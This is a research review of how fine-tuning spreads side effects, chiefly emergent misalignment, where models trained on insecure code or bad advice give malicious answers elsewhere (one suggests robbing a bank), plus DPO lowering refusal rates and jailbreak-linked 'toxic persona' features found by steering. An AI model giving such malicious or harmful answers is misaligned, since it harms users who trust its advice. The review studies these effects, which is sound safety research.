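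In an experiment meant to train models to refuse unsafe requests, DPO made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and in over 70% of the pairs both were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores prevented the drop, and raised refusal rates more than adding an ordinary training term for the preferred response. Training on up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were included.

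Ren and Sutherland give a different explanation for the falling probabilities, which they call squeezing. The dispreferred responses in a fixed dataset often already have low probability under the model, and pushing them down further moves probability to the model's most likely outputs. In their DPO runs, the log-probability of the most likely token at each position, summed over the response, rose from −113 to −63, while the log-probabilities of the other responses they tracked fell. As a remedy, they first trained the model on both the preferred and dispreferred responses, which made the dispreferred ones less unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the usual method's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

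*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* later reached a similar diagnosis for vision-language models. It attributes the problem to "easy negatives", which are dispreferred responses that the model already rejects but that still produce a large, noisy gradient. This supports the squeezing account but doesn't test the CHES score.

Training a model on its own responses should weaken squeezing, because those responses are fairly likely under the model, but it could also increase displacement if they resemble each other. The refusal experiment used the models' own responses and still produced a large drop, so squeezing of unlikely responses is probably not the whole cause. Ren and Sutherland regard the two explanations as compatible. They note that the upward push cancels the squeezing when both responses share the same context, which is always true at the first token but seldom at later ones. Varying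 the similarity of the responses and the probability of the dispreferred one separately could show how much each contributes.

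## Language models, where each token is a class

A language model chooses each token as a classifier chooses a class, with its vocabulary as the list of classes. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier, summed over the tokens of the answer, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, write it:

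L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Every term in the sum is an all-logit update because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers is therefore a targeted update only in a looser sense, where the answers to all other prompts take the place of the non-target classes.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, an answer is a sequence, so small changes in token probabilities multiply. If fine-tuning makes each of an answer's 100 tokens 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times more likely. Second, a behaviour is not a class. Words like "the" and "you" appear in helpful and harmful answers alike, so no group of logits represents harmful answers, and adding a constant to some logits can't correct them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) therefore looks for harmful behaviour in the difference between whole responses rather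 than in the prediction of a particular token. Researchers usually ask another language model to grade each answer, but these grades can't distinguish damaged features from misaligned readouts.

### Gradients from other positions

The image classifiers in the earlier examples have one activation vector and one loss per picture, but a language model has one of each at every position, and the loss at one token can change the features computed at another. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) uses this to explain why language models learn features that don't help to predict the next token.

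They pick the activation vector at one position and layer, then split the gradient by the path it takes:

- The direct part comes from the loss on the very next token and passes through the chosen vector.
- The pre-cached part also passes through the vector but comes from the losses on later tokens, which use it through attention (the operation that lets one position draw on earlier ones).
- The shared part does not pass through the vector at all. It still affects the vector, because the network applies the same weights at every position.

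Blocking the gradient at the vector and comparing the result with the full gradient gives each of the three parts, which sum exactly to the full gradient. The shared part is the closest counterpart to collateral change, because a step for one position changes the computation at all the others.

Rofin and colleagues tested this by training small networks with some of the paths removed. In one task, the network reads random tokens and must then produce the tokens that most often followed the letter A. Normal networks learn to detect an A while the tokens are still random, even though this doesn't help at that point. This feature was hardest to read in networks that had neither pre-caching nor shared weights between the two halves of the task. Networks without pre-caching never learned the task.

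They also measured how much each part contributed in an ordinary training run, using a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares affect which moves are legal next, and others don't. These are 95% confidence intervals for each part's total influence, where a positive number means that it pushed the network towards representing the square:

| Part of the gradient | squares that affect the next move | squares that don't |
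|---|---|---|
| direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network represents the irrelevant squares less accurately, but it still learns to represent them from the losses on other tokens. In a small model trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly affected simple grammatical features, which the model learned mostly from the direct part.

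This kind of attribution requires repeating the training run from the start. For Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, Rofin and colleagues could only remove features from the finished network and compare the effects on the next token with those on later tokens. The features with the most extreme ratios between the two effects often involved code and other formal text. These experiments show one way that training on some tokens can change features at others. None of them involves narrow fine-tuning, so they don't show how much this matters when someone fine-tunes a finished model.

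### Emergent misalignment

In language models, the best-known side effect of narrow training is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one kind of faulty answer also changes its answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

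*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect therefore depends on the request as well as the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same spread after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to get money. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

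Researchers disagree about what that is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists accounts based on a hidden persona, on the intent implied by the data and on the training process itself. It notes that the evidence for each comes from a different combination of models and data, so existing results can't show which account is right.

### Which features grew

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer, using text from pre-training (the long first stage of training, on general text). They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. To make the ranking consistent, they averaged over nine models trained on obviously wrong answers.

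From the 1,000 features that grew most, they selected the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment when changed artificially. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

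The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the tests. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the measured rate of misalignment was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the training answers were wrong for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning amplifies those that make the wrong answers more likely, because this lowers the loss. These personas also affect answers on other subjects, so those answers change too. In the feature-reader model, such a persona has a positive shortfall on the new data, meaning that when it is active, the model still gives the wrong answers too little probability.

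"Grew" means something slightly different here from amplification in the earlier sections. The autoencoder's directions stay fixed, so its activations can rise because a feature vector gets longer or because the network starts to detect the same pattern in more prompts. The crosscoder of Masip and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by using one list of activations for all checkpoints, but it introduces others.

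Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They added a control by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, so that features which merely respond to medicine or law cancel out. Fine-tuning made features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play more active, and features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant less active. But most of the 200 features whose activity changed the most had no obvious connection to misalignment, and the researchers chose the relevant ones by reading their descriptions.

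### Steering the features

Steering tests whether a feature that grows along with misalignment also causes it, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction, it gave misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

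Vetter and colleagues found that about a fifth of the features they selected caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same 200 almost never caused misalignment. In three of the models, random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features.

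The size of a feature's increase did not predict how well steering with it worked. Ranking features by growth can therefore identify candidates, but it doesn't measure their importance. The features that caused the most misalignment were also not always good at removing it. Steering strongly with a feature can produce bad behaviour through a mechanism that fine-tuning never used, so removing a feature from a misaligned model is a more informative test of what fine-tuning did.

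Nadaf tried this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with directions found before any fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answer twice, once after its speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Removing them from a misaligned model while it wrote eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The remaining misalignment could come from other features, or the removal may have been too weak.

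### Changing the training run

Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. This is more direct evidence than steering provides that fine-tuning depends on those directions. But the model also stopped giving bad advice in the field it was being trained on, so the intervention prevented the intended behavior as well as its spread to other fields. The random directions were not chosen to carry as much of the model's activity as the persona directions, which weakens the comparison.

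Blocking changes to the weights along the same directions had almost no effect (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7%). This may be because the existing weights can still change activations along these directions if their inputs change. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, so the difference in their results may not be due only to blocking activations instead of weight changes.

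His measurements of the first training step fit a simple persona account less well. A step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational request, but a step on ordinary chat data pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time and those trained on insecure code 1.8% to 5.2%, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o did not reappear. All these results come from a single model.

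Changing the training data gives another kind of evidence. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features they had used for steering, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did when a language model first rewrote their content as questions and answers.

So it isn't enough for the training data to activate the right features. The feature-reader model may explain why. In a story about a villain, the text already makes cruel remarks likely, so training may need to raise their probability very little. An ordinary medical question doesn't make a harmful answer likely, so the model can predict one only by changing how it responds to ordinary questions. The same reasoning fits the educational request for insecure code, which gives the model a harmless reason to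 expect it.

Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style made the difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence that it was the form. They fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted online to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Since even the upvoted answers caused some, part of the effect may come from a loss of earlier safety training rather than the growth of a persona.

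Reversing the damage takes little training. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code. A classifier can also recover quickly when given a new readout, but this fine-tuning could change every layer, so the recovery doesn't show that the original features had survived intact.

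### Overlapping directions and similar prompts

The persona account assumes that harmful answers on different subjects share a feature. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation, superposition, in which the directions of different features overlap. According to Vetter and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning data are more likely to cause emergent misalignment if they activate features close to toxic features. Minegishi and colleagues also use this closeness to filter fine-tuning data.

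The single linear layer described earlier makes clear what such an account needs. A step on training prompt x moves the activation vector of another prompt x′ by η (x · x′) g. If a toxic feature has the unit direction φ, its reading on the other prompt changes by

η (x · x′)(g · φ)

The factor g · φ is the overlap between the direction of the update and the toxic feature, and x · x′ measures how similarly the network represents the two prompts. If x has length 1, x · x′ is 0.5, and the cosine between g and φ is 0.4, the toxic reading on the other prompt rises by a fifth of the distance that the training prompt's activation vector moves. Overlap can therefore determine which features rise together, but it can't make them rise on a prompt that has nothing in common with the training data.

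Features for insecure code and malicious speech may point in similar directions because both represent harmful intent, rather than because they were crowded together by accident. Wang and colleagues found that their ten features were more similar in direction to each other than random features were, which either explanation would predict. Filtering out the data nearest to toxic features could also work just because it removes the most harmful examples. A stricter test would change how much the features overlap while keeping their meaning and the training data the same.

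The other factor, the similarity of the prompts, has more direct support. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's activations. They then fine-tuned the model and graded how harmful its answers were. Prompts closer to the average fine-tuning prompt received more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

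The figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer in each model. In every dataset except insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gave the model more room for a harmful answer. The figure shows a correlation, as does a related finding by Zhang and colleagues that fine-tuning moved the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions, and more so when the two had overlapped beforehand.

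Askin and colleagues varied the training data to find out which kind of similarity matters. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one of three fields (medicine, finance or sports) and one of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising), then tested every combination. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field. Li and colleagues found something similar when they rewrote medical advice as computer code. Across their models and datasets, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as advice or chat with the same content.

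Askin and colleagues ran a controlled version of the experiment on a small network, using artificial tasks that each had two equally valid answers. They trained the network to give the first answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the second on one task in one field. The second answer spread to other tasks and fields, and again it spread more to the same task in other fields than to other tasks in the same field. Since neither answer is harmful, the spread doesn't require a toxic persona. But the network may have learned a single switch between first and second answers, which would have much the same effect as a persona. The change spread more widely from tasks the network had learned well, perhaps because the network uses the same computation for those tasks in every field.

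Li and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence against a universal misalignment feature. For each model, they computed a direction, the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. In one model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

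These low cosines don't rule out a common persona feature. An average difference mixes many features, and two unit vectors that share a component of length 0.3 but are otherwise at right angles have a cosine of only 0.09. The increase after removal is harder to explain, but without a random direction for comparison, it's unclear how specific the effect is. Nadaf reports close agreement (0.90) between three misaligned models, but all three had trained on advice, where Li and colleagues also found agreement.

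Li and colleagues also argue that a general persona should make a model about equally harmful on every prompt. As this predicts, the correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08 for models instructed to be evil, compared with −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. But for one of the four models, Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The evidence best fits a mixed account, in which fine-tuning strengthens persona features that the model already has, but mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

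### Interference in larger models

If accidental overlap between features causes collateral change, larger models should show less of it, because they have more dimensions to keep features apart. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) studies this for rare tasks during pre-training. It begins with a toy model in which many tasks share one layer of limited width. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces that task's loss. The best layer of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

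A narrow layer can briefly learn a rare task's feature, but training on the common tasks then overwrites it because the layer still makes errors on them. A wide layer already fits the common tasks well, so they produce only weak gradients. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of these gradients is at most proportional to the square root of the remaining loss on the common tasks. Reducing that loss to a quarter halves the limit, so the rare feature is more likely to last until its task appears again.

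They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted 100 examples of an artificial comparison task every 100 batches. In the neurons that mattered most for the task, they measured the cosine between the task's gradient and the gradient from the rest of the text. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 for a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) for one with a billion. Between insertions, the larger models also retained more of what they had learned.

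A positive cosine means that a small step on ordinary text would help the task, so the figure of 0.10 is not itself evidence of conflict. The wide variation is more relevant, because it means ordinary text changes the task's weights unpredictably. Some of the decline with size is geometric, since random directions are closer to perpendicular in a larger space, which is also why extra width should help. The measurement covers one artificial task and a selected group of neurons in models that were still in pre-training, so it may not apply to fine-tuning.

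Researchers have found emergent misalignment both in models with half a billion parameters and in GPT-4o, so larger size has not eliminated it. More width can separate features that overlap only because the model has too few dimensions, but it does not lead a model to separate answers that depend on the same feature.
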